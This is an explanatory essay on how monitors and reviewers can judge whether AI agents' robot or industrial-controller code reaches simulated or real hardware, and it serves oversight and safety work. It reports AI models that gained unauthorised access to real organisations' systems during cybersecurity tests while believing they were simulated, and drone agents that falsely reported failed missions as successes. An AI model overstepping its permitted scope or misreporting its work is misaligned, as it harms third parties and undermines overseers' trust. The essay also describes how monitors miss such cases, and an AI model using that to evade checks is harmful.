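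An SSH tunnel to a plant's PLC is misleading too, because the agent's TCP connection ends at the SSH program on its own computer. The packets the agent receives have that computer's settings, even though the agent's commands go on to the plant.

The TTL is easier to use on a plant's own network than across the internet, because there may be no router between the agent and the controller. A reply that arrives with a TTL of 30 fits an S7-1200 but not a simulator on an ordinary Linux computer. That is moderate evidence of a real controller, though it doesn't show what the controller is connected to.

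### A real PLC with no process attached

Network fingerprints can't distinguish a spare PLC on a training bench from one in production, because the spare is also a real device, with genuine TTL values, TCP settings, and Modbus replies.

For *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues searched Shodan for Mitsubishi controllers and found that many of those in Japan had addresses belonging to a research organisation. They thought these were most likely honeypots, possibly made from real controllers not connected to any industrial process. They concluded that the only way to recognise such a honeypot is to compare the commands sent to its actuators with the readings from its sensors.

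*A Survey of Honeypots and Honeynets for Internet of Things* (2021) lists several decoys that use real PLCs, including an imitation smart factory with four PLCs.

Suppose a PLC's log shows that it switched on a pump that delivers 10 litres a second into a tank with a floor area of 5 square metres. If nothing is draining the tank, the level should rise by 2 millimetres a second. If the level reading doesn't change at all, there may be no tank, although a broken pump or sensor would give the same result. If the level rises at about the right rate and stops when the pump stops, the PLC is connected to something that behaves like a tank. A monitor should look for this in existing logs, because switching on an unidentified pump to see what happens would defeat the purpose of the check.

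A system that behaves like a real tank could still be a simulator. *ICSLure* (Pironti, Furfaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a honeypot built around a real Siemens S7-1200 PLC and a simulated wind turbine. A Raspberry Pi reads the PLC's output signals and sends them to a turbine model in Simulink. The PLC receives the simulated wind and rotor speeds as voltages on its inputs.

When the PLC's program releases the brakes and sets the blades to 1 degree, the simulated rotor can speed up. If the wind becomes too strong, the program turns the blades to 95 degrees to slow the rotor. The readings are consistent with the commands even though there is no turbine. PX4's hardware-in-the-loop simulation is the equivalent for drones.

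Comparing commands with readings can expose an idle PLC, but it can't rule out a good plant simulator. Someone has to follow the wires from the PLC's terminals to rule that out.

### From exposed hosts to an agent's target

The percentages in these surveys would be a poor starting estimate of the chance that an agent's target is simulated, because the surveys counted only machines that anyone on the internet could reach. A simulator that an agent starts usually accepts connections only from the same computer or container, and a drone on a USB cable has no internet address. An internet scan would probably have found none of Ramos Silva and Burke's drones, simulated or physical. The share of agents' targets that are simulated is probably far higher than the 16 per cent in the last ROS survey.

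The operator of a honeypot wants visitors to take it for a real controller, so a convincing reply is weak evidence that the controller is real. A simulator's developers usually have no reason to hide what it is, so a default value or a simulator's name is more trustworthy in ordinary engineering work than on an unknown internet host. Not finding one is also slightly more informative, provided that someone has looked where it would normally appear.

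In the first ROS survey, DeMarinis and colleagues kept separate groups for empty and unclassified hosts, so they reported fewer robots, but fewer of those were doubtful. A monitor that has to choose between "simulated" and "physical" will put tutorials in the physical group, as the 2023 survey did. It also needs a third label, for targets with no evidence either way.

The surveys are most relevant when an agent's code connects to a public address that nobody on the project recognises, because it could be one of the hosts surveyed. If the code writes to that address over Modbus, someone should stop it before working out whether the target is a honeypot, since the machine belongs to somebody else and may be running a pump.

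## Experiments and incidents with agents on simulated and real targets

Researchers who run experiments with agents choose the target, so they know whether it is simulated or real, and their records show what an agent's code, settings and messages look like for a known target. In internet surveys of robots, researchers usually can't find out which hosts were real.

### DroneServer: the same code on simulated and real drones

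The largest set of such records comes from Ramos Silva and Burke. Their server, DroneServer, gives the model 98 tools, and they tested it with ten missions written in plain English. The simplest is to climb to 20 metres, hover for about ten seconds and land, and another is to fly a square with 60-metre sides. In two safety missions, including one to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, the drone should not fly at all.

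Eleven model configurations each attempted eight of the missions five times on a simulated ArduPilot quadcopter and five times on a simulated PX4 quadcopter. Smaller sets of trials covered the other two missions, more models and the real aircraft. Of the 1,037 scored trials, 914 succeeded. Only 27 trials used a real aircraft, and 25 of those succeeded. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the real flights as demonstrations and never combine them with simulated ones in a success rate.

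Because of this imbalance, a monitor that labelled every trial "simulated" would be right 1,010 times out of 1,037 (97.4 per cent) but would miss every real flight. Anyone testing a monitor therefore has to count the missed real flights separately.

Earlier research also favors simulators. Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 systems in which language models control drones and counted 59 combinations of a system and a model family, nine of which involved a real aircraft. A script from a research project is therefore more likely to target a simulator, but published demonstrations don't reliably show what agents do at a company that flies drones every day.

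The same server code ran on both kinds of target, so it gave no clue, and neither did the network addresses. Ramos Silva and Burke put the server, the simulators and the links to the real drones on one private network with no ports open to the internet. A simulator on another machine and a drone's onboard computer both had remote addresses on that network. (Before they closed the network, their PX4 simulator accepted commands from anyone on the internet, so a survey could have found it and counted it as an exposed drone.)

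Reply times were also a poor guide to whether a drone was real. The median tool call took 211 milliseconds with simulated ArduPilot and 377 with simulated PX4. On the real drones, reading the position took about 130 milliseconds with ArduPilot and 1,130 with PX4. The comparison is rough because the simulator figures cover all kinds of call, not just position readings, but the two real drones differed from each other more than either differed from its simulated counterpart. The models also had the drones hover for similar times, with a median of 8.3 seconds in simulation and 8.0 on the real aircraft, although some of the real flights had different instructions.

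The best clue in the study came from a barometer fault on the ArduPilot drone. Nearby electronics had warmed the barometer by about 10 °C, and air from the propellers cooled it again at take-off. Each degree of cooling registered as a climb of 0.5 to 0.9 metres, so the autopilot descended to compensate while the altitude display stayed steady.

An agent reading a drone's telemetry traced a fault by comparing the barometer's temperature with the error in height, and a human pilot confirmed the diagnosis by cooling the drone before a flight. If an agent asks for barometer temperatures and then suggests cooling the aircraft, the aircraft is almost certainly real, because few people would build that fault into a simulator.

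### What changed on the flight days

The server's settings differed on the real aircraft, and a human safety pilot stood by:

| Flight-day difference | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross) just inside a 20-foot netted cage | A real aircraft, moderately; a simulated rehearsal could use the same boundary |
| A height limit of 3 metres | A real aircraft in a small space, moderately |
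| A speed limit of 2 metres per second | A real aircraft, weakly |
| A safety pilot who can take over by radio | A real aircraft, strongly, if there is evidence that the pilot was there |

The geofence and the height limit are more informative together because they enclose a space about the size of a large room. A simulated drone can fly 60-metre squares as easily as smaller ones, so it seldom needs limits that tight.

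These limits were in the server's settings, so a monitor that saw only the agent's tool calls could easily have missed them. It might have seen the server refuse a command, as it did with a target 30 metres outside the real ArduPilot drone's fence. But the server also refused out-of-bounds commands in simulation, so a refusal helps distinguish the two only if it reveals where the boundary is.

Ramos Silva and Burke also changed the prompt. In the simulator trials, they told the model in its standing instructions that the aircraft was a simulator. For the real flights, they replaced that statement with a paragraph explaining that the vehicle was real, that a safety layer on the server limited every command, and that a human safety pilot could take over. They left the rest of the instructions unchanged.

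Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, flew the take-off, hover and landing mission on the real ArduPilot drone in 26 seconds, using ten tool calls. With the new paragraph in its instructions, it ran a pre-flight health check that it had skipped when told the drone was simulated.

The health check may not be a sign of real hardware, because it is a single observation of one model. Models vary from run to run, so the check might have appeared without the new paragraph. That paragraph also mentioned the safety layer and the pilot, and either could have prompted more caution.

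The instructions and the aircraft also changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Separating them would require running many missions on both simulated and real aircraft, with each kind described to the model as simulated in some runs and real in others. Telling a model that a real drone is simulated would be risky with the propellers on. If the check depends only on the description, it is evidence of what the model was told, and a reviewer can learn that more easily by reading the prompt.

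The mission messages varied more than the standing instructions. In one task, models from five providers had to "roll" an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land. All five completed it on both the ArduPilot and the PX4 drone. The operator adjusted the target height and the pre-flight instructions during the day, and in one version explained that PX4 disarms if the drone doesn't take off within ten seconds. Changes like these suggest real hardware, though people also adjust prompts when a simulator doesn't work as expected.

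### Project Fetch: an agent that started on the robot

In DeCamp's drone project, the agent's software flew in simulation before it connected to an aircraft, so the change of target left traces. An agent can also start on real hardware, as in *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), where Claude Opus 4.7 programmed an off-the-shelf robot dog without a human partner.

The experiment repeated one from August 2025, in which two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts programmed the same kind of robot. Only one team could use Claude. At the time, Ilie and colleagues also checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot.

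In three separate trials, the newer model attempted five tasks: connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a program for driving the robot, tracking the robot's path, and detecting a beach ball.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
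| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 failed at a sixth task, fetching the ball automatically. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but not with enough control to bring it back. The human teams' programs had also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

Ilie and colleagues report that the researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code into the robot, entered the first prompt, and then approved commands and each move to the next task. They describe no simulator stage. Because the first connection was to the robot, a monitor that waits for an agent to switch from a simulator to hardware would have had nothing to detect.

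Opus 4.7 completed the five tasks in about 12 minutes, so someone who reviewed the logs at the end of the day would have found out hours after the robot moved. In the 2025 experiment, a runaway robot almost hit one of the teams. An alert therefore has to come when the agent first connects to the robot, before it writes the driving program.

In this set-up, the researcher was the best source of evidence because they had plugged in the cable. A system that asks a person to approve commands could also ask them, once, what is connected to the computer. Code length would not have helped, since programs of very different lengths controlled the same kind of robot.

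### AeroGen: one generated program for both targets

*AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) describes a system that turns a few lines of plain English into a Python program for a drone mission. The system adds information about the drone, the available computers and the flight area to the model's prompt. It can then run the program in Gazebo and compare the simulated flight with the expected one. Once it passes, the same program can control the physical drone.

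Astu and Simmhan describe running the same code on real and simulated drones as part of AeroGen's design, but they don't report flying one identical file on both. The design is still plausible, because AeroGen's programs call the high-level functions of a drone platform that hides the differences between drones. *AeroDaaS* (2026), an earlier paper on that platform, reports six applications that ran through the same interfaces on real and simulated drones.

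The missions were different enough in size to offer some clues:

| Mission | Target | Path or area | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Gazebo | 600 m | 10 m | 2 m/s |
| Delivery | Real drone | 42 m | 2 m | 0.25 m/s |
| Farm survey | Gazebo | 900 m² | 3 m | 2 m/s |
| Farm survey | Real drone | 100 m² | 1.5 m | 0.25 m/s |
| Cable inspection | Gazebo | 100 m | 44 m | 0.1 to 0.5 m/s |
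| Search and track | Real drone | 25 m | 1.5 m | 0.1 to 1 m/s |

Slow flights can be simulated, although the delivery and survey missions suggest that they are real. In the cable inspection, a simulated drone had to move slowly past the cable while a camera model scanned for it. The real search flight also reached twice the inspection's top speed.

Of the six flights, the real ones were at 2 metres or below and the simulated ones at 3 metres or above. That fits DroneServer's 3-metre limit, but both studies used small drones in small spaces. The same cutoff would misclassify a real farm drone working at 30 metres as simulated, so flight height is only weak evidence outside projects like these.

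The context that AeroGen adds to the prompt is a better clue to whether the target is simulated or real than the program it generates. A description of a small city with radio towers fits the Gazebo world, while a search area of 8 by 4 metres fits a test on a campus field. A reviewer should keep this context with the program, because someone may later reuse the program without it. The context is not conclusive, since it could describe a simulated copy of a real field.

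### Prompts and comments that name the target

Sometimes a prompt or a code comment states outright what the target is:

```python
# SITL only, do not run on the real drone
drone = mavutil.mavlink_connection(os.environ["DRONE_LINK"])
```

The comment is reasonable evidence of what its writer intended. But the program connects to whatever address is in `DRONE_LINK`, and changing that variable doesn't update the comment.

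An agent may have written the comment because its prompt mentioned a simulator, and it may later tell the user that it tested the program in simulation. A reviewer who counted the prompt, the comment and the final message as three independent clues would then be too confident, because all three come from the same claim.

A comment that points towards hardware deserves more attention than one that points towards simulation, because trusting an outdated "SITL only" comment could get someone hurt.

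### When the prompt was wrong

Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, none involving a robot, show how badly a prompt can mislead a model. The tests asked a model to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers, but in these incidents the models reached real systems belonging to other organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during testing. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left internet access open. Neither company knew about the open connection at the time.

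After OpenAI reported an incident with its own models in July 2026, Anthropic searched old records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, covering six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no other incident as serious.

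The addresses in the transcripts were better evidence than the prompts. A monitor that relied on the prompts would have labelled all seven runs as simulated. For robots, the closest equivalent to scanning transcripts for addresses is searching an agent's records for serial paths, board numbers and output settings, whatever the prompt says about the target. The SIMSTATE check in mavlink-mcp also doesn't depend on what anyone told the agent.

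These incidents show that a false description of a target as simulated can last for months when nobody compares it with the addresses the agent reaches. They don't show how often prompts that describe a simulation are wrong. Anthropic was looking for runs in which a model did harm, so its count would leave out runs with the same false prompt but no harm. The task was also unusual, because the models were told to break into something.

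### What agents say about their targets

The same runs test whether a monitor can rely on an agent's own account. Anthropic wrote in its July report that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September because the claim had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

The clearest case involves a run of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from that run, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and didn't address the question in the rest.

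An internal research model spent much longer on the question and ran its own tests. While doing so, it classed 31 per cent of the evidence as real, whereas a separate copy that saw each piece in isolation classed 66 per cent as real. The model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

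Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. An agent can therefore be right about whether a target is real and still be wrong about whether it has permission to act on it, so a monitor for robots should record the two separately.

Some of the evidence that misled the models would mislead people too. The research model decided that a 0.155-second reply was too fast for a real connection, but the model was on the real internet. DroneServer's real ArduPilot drone returned its position even faster, in about 0.13 seconds. Mythos 5 also took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign that someone had staged them, but the year was correct.

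A model's explanation can also mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the old runs, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor may therefore work better if it sees the tool results without the agent's commentary. The 79 per cent figure is encouraging, but anyone planning to use such a monitor would also need to measure how often it mistakes simulated results for real ones.

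Anthropic also changed the evidence in replays. When there were stronger signs of a real system at one point in the Mythos 5 run, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, although in 22 per cent of the replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

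A robot's tools could use the same approach. If a server has identified a physical flight controller, it could begin its reply to the agent by stating plainly that the hardware is real. The timing probably matters, because in another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A drone server should therefore repeat the notice before each arming command. Nobody has shown that this works for robots, but trying it would take little effort.

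The DroneServer trials are another reason to be cautious about an agent's statements. In 62 of the 123 failed trials, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded, and in 30 of those 62 it was repeating a success message from the server. An agent may well repeat a tool's "simulated flight complete" message in the same way, and its statement is then only as reliable as the tool.

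### Signs that gave a simulated habitat away

In Anthropic's incidents, models mistook real systems for simulated ones. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) studied agents whose target was always simulated. The agents ran the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar habitat built on BioSim, a simulator that originated in research at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Their instructions were to keep four crew members alive and never mentioned a simulation.

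The main experiment tested whether hostile messages could change the agents' behaviour. In early runs, though, some agents worked out that the habitat wasn't real, and Habdank recorded what had given it away. Most of these signs can also appear on a real robot:

| Sign in the habitat | How a real robot could produce it |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings of zero at the start | A sensor is unplugged or still starting |
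| Timestamps that count from zero | The board counts from when it powers on |
| Two readings with the same timestamp | The server returns stored telemetry, as DroneServer can |
| Placeholder names for the crew | Nobody changed the default names |
| Sensor names that match BioSim's | Engineers copied a simulator's interface |

The sensor names are the strongest of these signs because they point to a particular simulator. One agent found even stronger evidence when it opened files outside its working folder and saw that they described a test. A reviewer with access to the same computer can look for such files too.

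Habdank then corrected the faults, and the agents almost stopped mentioning a simulation in the reports they wrote. Words such as "simulation" and "simulator" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes. The models' reasoning, where Habdank had a record of it, was different. This table counts episodes in which such a word appeared before any hostile message arrived:

| Model | Episodes with a simulation word in the reasoning |
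|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 54 of 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 of 69 |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 of 140 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 33 |

A monitor that saw only the written reports would have missed nearly all of these mentions. Habdank had no reasoning from the Claude models or GPT-5.6 to search, so the lack of such mentions from them isn't evidence of anything.

Even when a monitor can read an agent's reasoning, the word "simulation" is weak evidence that the target is a simulator. Grok 4.7 used such words in 75 per cent of its episodes on a simulated habitat, and Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated in 72 per cent of its actions. These figures come from different models and measure different things, but they give no reason to think that agents mention simulation mainly when they are in a simulator. Agents doing robot work also often have ordinary reasons to use the word, such as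 simulating a path before sending it to a real arm.

Taken together, DroneServer, the cybersecurity tests and the habitat cover every combination of description and target:

| Case | What the prompt said or implied | What the target was |
|---|---|---|
| DroneServer's simulator trials | Simulated | Simulated |
| DroneServer's flights in the cage | Real | Real |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents | Simulated | Real |
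| Habdank's habitat | Real | Simulated |

### How well could a reviewer classify these programs?

None of these studies had anyone judge from an agent's code what it was controlling, so we don't have an error rate for that task. Every target in Project Fetch was real and every target in the habitat study was simulated, so neither could supply one. They can show that a clue occurs, but not whether it is less common on the other kind of target. Anthropic's incidents show that prompts and agents' statements can be wrong, but they came to light because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often that happens. AeroGen includes both simulated and real flights, but their distances and heights differ so much that a reviewer could learn to recognise the size of the test field instead of real hardware.

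DroneServer comes closest to a fair test, because some missions ran through the same server on both simulated and real targets. Ramos Silva and Burke also released the prompts, tool calls and drone messages for 1,104 flights. Someone could remove the prompts, addresses and flight limits from those records, then ask reviewers or a monitor to label each flight as simulated or real.

Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt, because only 27 scored flights were real. If a reviewer misses a fraction *m* of real flights, the chance of missing none of 27 is:

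(1 − *m*)²⁷

For *m* = 0.105 this is about 0.05, so a reviewer who would miss about one real flight in ten still has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The calculation treats the flights as independent, which is generous because the drones shared one design and flew in a cage. The records contain only ordinary SITL and real aircraft, so the test wouldn't show whether a reviewer could recognise a real flight controller running a simulation with its motors enabled.

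## Combining the clues into a judgement

Most cases involve several conflicting clues. Forensic scientists have the same problem with fibres, glass and DNA, and their way of combining evidence also works for robot code. However, no published study seems to have measured how often people or monitors correctly judge whether agent-written code targets a simulator or real hardware.

The nearest work compares how programs perform in simulation and on real hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, covers whether programs that succeed in simulation also succeed on a robot. In one system it describes, 8 of 10 did. *EmbedGym* (2026) compares how agent-written firmware scores in an emulator and on physical boards. In both cases the researchers already knew which target was real, so the results don't measure how well anyone can tell the two apart.

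### Odds and likelihood ratios

If an agent has one hardware session for every 50 simulator sessions, the starting odds that a session targets hardware are 1 to 50, a probability of about 2 per cent.

Each clue then has a likelihood ratio. ENFSI (2024), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, defines this as the probability of a finding if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Here that means:

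likelihood ratio = (how often the clue occurs with hardware) / (how often it occurs with a simulator)

A ratio of 10 favours hardware, a ratio of 0.5 favours a simulator, and a ratio of 1 tells you nothing. To combine independent clues, multiply:

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ...

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, explains that the odds after one clue become the starting odds for the next.

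The starting odds have to come from information separate from the clues, a condition that *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) includes in its definition. A company could base them on the share of last year's sessions in which its agents commanded hardware. But someone who chose low starting odds because the address was local can't count that address again as a clue.

A ratio also needs two measurements, and researchers often have only one. Mladenov and colleagues identified 115 Siemens-protocol honeypots from known default values. Their other signs, such as a hosting company's address or many open ports, would have caught 91.3 per cent of these. To get a ratio, they would also need to know how often confirmed real controllers show the same signs.

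### Clues copied from one template

Suppose an agent's project contains a command giving the user access to serial ports, a baud rate of 57600, a calibration function and a comment about the real drone. If each is three times as common in hardware projects as in simulator projects, multiplying gives a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 in favour of hardware. But if the agent copied all four from one template, the other three will appear wherever the first does, whatever the target is, so the four together favour hardware by a factor of only about 3.

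*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on combining evidence about trust, calls it double counting when evidence from the same origin is counted more than once. The remedy is to trace each clue to its origin and count each origin once.

Dependence between clues can also make the product of their ratios too small. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives an example about whether a DNA sample came from someone of Samoan origin. Multiplying the ratios for the separate genetic markers gives 163, while the exact calculation gives 302.

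### A local address with a router behind it

An agent's script connects to `127.0.0.1:14550` and is about to order a take-off. The heartbeat comes from ArduPilot. The shell history contains this command, a shorter form of one in mavlink-mcp's documentation:

```
mavlink-routerd -e 127.0.0.1:14550 /dev/ttyACM0:57600
```

The script's local port is connected to a serial device. Earlier in the session, someone ran a compass calibration. A monitor now requests SIMSTATE, a message that only ArduPilot's simulation firmware sends. Heartbeats continue to arrive, but no SIMSTATE message does.

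The two propositions are a real aircraft with normal firmware and ArduPilot's SITL on an ordinary computer. **All the percentages below are invented for illustration.**

| Clue | With hardware | With SITL | Ratio | Odds of hardware | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | | | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Local address | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Router command, among sessions with a local address | 75% | 0.5% | 150 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
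| Compass calibration | 10% | 2% | 5 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| No SIMSTATE after a request | 100% | 5% | 20 | 150 to 1 | 99.3% |

The third row covers only sessions with a local address because the first two clues are connected. The router makes a serial device available at a local address, so once we know about the router, the address is no longer a sign of simulation.

If every session with this router command also has a local address, the command appears in 30 per cent of all hardware sessions and 0.4 per cent of all SITL sessions, a ratio of 75. That ratio already accounts for both clues, so multiplying it by 0.5 for the address would wrongly halve it to 37.5.

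All the clues together have a ratio of 7,500, but the conclusion depends on the starting odds:

- On a university bench where half the sessions use hardware, the final odds are 7,500 to 1.
- At a company with one hardware session for every 5,000 simulator sessions, they are only 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

In both places, a ratio of this size counts as "strong support" on ENFSI's example scale. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, warns that such support doesn't by itself make one proposition more likely than the other.

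The result also depends on the invented percentages, and ENFSI recommends trying different ones. Suppose developers here switch between targets so often that an old router command is in the history of 5 per cent of local simulator sessions. With starting odds of 1 to 50, the final odds are then 15 to 1 instead of 150 to 1. If the calibration and router commands also came from the same set-up guide, the calibration adds nothing and the odds fall to 3 to 1.

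If nobody had requested SIMSTATE either, its absence might have a ratio of only 2, and the odds would be 3 to 10 against hardware. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly distinguishes finding none of a material from there being none. Requesting SIMSTATE takes a few seconds and is more useful here than the calibration.

When a ratio is based only on experience, ENFSI asks the expert to assign numbers to the probabilities behind it, while the Regulator asks for a description in words and a clear statement that the ratio rests on experience. For robot code, it makes sense to work with numbers, because they expose double counting, but to give the verdict in words, because "99.3 per cent" would suggest measurements that nobody has made.

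### Three default rules

Few people will do this arithmetic for every session, so a monitor needs a default rule.

One rule is to assume simulation when the address is local. Applying it requires only the connection string and rarely interrupts anyone. It works best in a cloud container with no USB devices or tunnels, where a local address is very unlikely to reach real hardware.

One rule is to **assume hardware unless there is evidence of a simulator**. Chen and colleagues used it to label robots on the internet. It suits a factory that keeps a list of its test servers, since anything not on the list is probably real equipment.

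**Withholding a verdict until the target replies** works best when a program between the agent and the vehicle can hold commands back and the simulator identifies itself. The gate in mavlink-mcp does this for ArduPilot, and assumes the target is real hardware if no SIMSTATE message arrives.

The next table, whose counts are also invented, shows how the rules might perform over 1,000 sessions in three places. A false alarm means treating a simulator as hardware, and a miss means treating hardware as a simulator.

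| Place | Simulation if local | Hardware unless shown | Wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's simulator project: 990 simulated, 10 real | 50 false alarms, 3 misses | 200 false alarms, 1 miss | 50 false alarms, no misses |
| University bench: 600 simulated, 400 real | 60 false alarms, 280 misses | 120 false alarms, 40 misses | 30 false alarms, 20 misses |
| Factory controller: 200 test servers, 800 real | 80 false alarms, 80 misses | 100 false alarms, 8 misses | All 1,000 undecided |

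The local-address rule does worst on the bench, where most of the real boards are behind routers. The hardware rule's 40 misses come from old simulator commands still in the history. Waiting for a reply misses 20 boards that run simulation firmware with their motors enabled.

In the factory, the monitor can't identify the target by waiting, because a test server and a real controller send the same Modbus replies. Holding back every write would prevent unexpected movement, but it would also stop all work.

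For the hobbyist, the hardware rule produces 200 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are correct. On the bench, 75 per cent of the same rule's alarms are correct. Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer intrusion detection systems. When the event is rare, the false alarm rate limits a system's usefulness, and Axelsson estimated that the rate might have to be as low as 1 in 100,000.

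How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm a miss could do. A monitor should raise an alert when:

odds of hardware > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

If a miss with a palm-sized drone is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the threshold is 1 to 20. If a miss with a large press is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 to 10,000. At odds of 1 to 100, as in the worked case after the first clue, the monitor would ask about the press but not the drone.

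I would therefore use the hardware rule in the factory, and on the bench I would wait for a reply and check the output settings. The local-address rule is reasonable for a hobbyist who doesn't own a drone.

### What to check first

The cheapest check depends on what someone can see. None of these should involve moving an actuator to find out whether it is real.

| Who is looking | First | Next | Last |
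|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | Find the connection string and anything that can override it | Read the launch files and robot description | Ask for the actual launch command and a list of connected devices |
| Tool-call monitor | Search the session for simulator launches, serial paths and routers | See which process is listening on the port | Before arming, request the board number, simulation messages and output settings |
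| Network observer | Look up the address in the site's equipment list | Read the message contents, including any Modbus writes | Compare past commands with sensor readings, then ask the site |
| Person beside the machine | Look for a battery, propellers and moving parts | Tilt the board and watch the displayed horizon | Trace the sensor and output wires |

Some launch flags show immediately whether the code targets real hardware. For example, `--backend fake` starts mavlink-mcp with a drone that exists only in memory, so there is no link to trace.

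The easiest check may be to ask the person who approves the agent's commands, though they can be wrong about a connection that someone else set up.

Leaving the search to the agent is risky. In *EmbedGym*, 43.1 per cent of failures happened because the agent overlooked a bug visible in its own simulator output.

Once the odds are well below the alert threshold, the remaining checks can wait. If the odds are above it, someone should hold the command before doing the slower checks.

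### Three answers instead of one

A useful verdict gives a separate answer, with a confidence, to each of the three questions posed at the start. ENFSI points out that a likelihood ratio compares only two propositions and that both may be false, as can happen with mixed rigs.

Suppose an agent connects to a local port, SIMSTATE messages arrive, and the board number belongs to a known flight controller. Both clues are right, because a real board is flying a simulated aircraft. If the board's output mask also enables four motor channels, the simulated flight can turn real motors. Someone who weighs only "simulator" against "real aircraft" could miss this. They might give SIMSTATE a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulator and the board number the same ratio in favour of a real aircraft. The two would cancel out, and the clues would seem to provide no information.

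The second short case is a write to a Modbus coil at a public address that nobody on the project recognises. The reply repeats the coil and value, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. In January 2025, Mladenov and colleagues found 42,661 apparently real Modbus hosts on the internet and 4,638 suspected honeypots, so the starting odds of a real controller are roughly 9 to 1. Those odds are probably a little high, because the count of real hosts would include some test servers.

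More replies might not help much. Pironti and colleagues report that in earlier tests, Siemens' engineering software exposed several software honeypots but couldn't distinguish an idle PLC from one in use.

| Case | What does the code name? | What actually answers? | Can anything move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local address with a router | A local port that the router connects to a serial device; high confidence | A physical board with normal firmware; moderate confidence, or high if the router is still running | Unknown, so assume yes; nobody has checked the battery or propellers |
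| Simulation firmware with outputs enabled | A local port; high confidence | A real board flying a simulated aircraft; high confidence | Yes, if the motors have power; high confidence that the software allows it |
| Modbus write to an unidentified controller | A public address and one coil; high confidence | Probably a real controller; moderate confidence | Unknown, so assume yes and stop writing |

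In the first case, the clues fit a real aircraft and a board in normal flight mode with simulated sensors equally well, so someone still has to check the board.

Confidence in one column shouldn't carry over to the next. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly treats where a trace came from and what someone did as separate questions.

### Records that settle a dispute

If a motor starts unexpectedly, people will later disagree about what was connected. These records would settle most of it:

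- the launch command, environment variables and settings files, with times
- the router or tunnel configuration, and the process that was listening on the port
- the vehicle's raw replies, including its board number and any unique identifier
- the output settings just before arming, and any later changes
- a dated photograph of the wiring, battery and propellers
- each search that found nothing, with what the searcher looked for and where

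The log should come from the server that commands the vehicle, because a flight can outlast the program that started it. Ramos Silva and Burke ran a 37.8-minute mission that continued while the client program was disconnected for 4 minutes, so a log kept only by that client would have a gap. In mavlink-mcp, the `describe_vehicle` tool also lists the parameters that the server changed when it connected, which helps separate the agent's changes from the server's.

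The reasoning needs a record too. ENFSI recommends assigning probabilities to possible findings before examining the evidence, so that the result doesn't influence the probabilities. A team could write down its starting odds and ratios when it sets up a monitor, and note any later changes.

A record of a device's network address should include the date, because addresses change. Mladenov and colleagues found that only 68 per cent of the apparently real industrial devices they saw in January 2024 were still at the same addresses in April. Reassignment by internet providers seems to explain most of the change. An investigator who connects to an address from an old log may therefore reach somebody else's machine.
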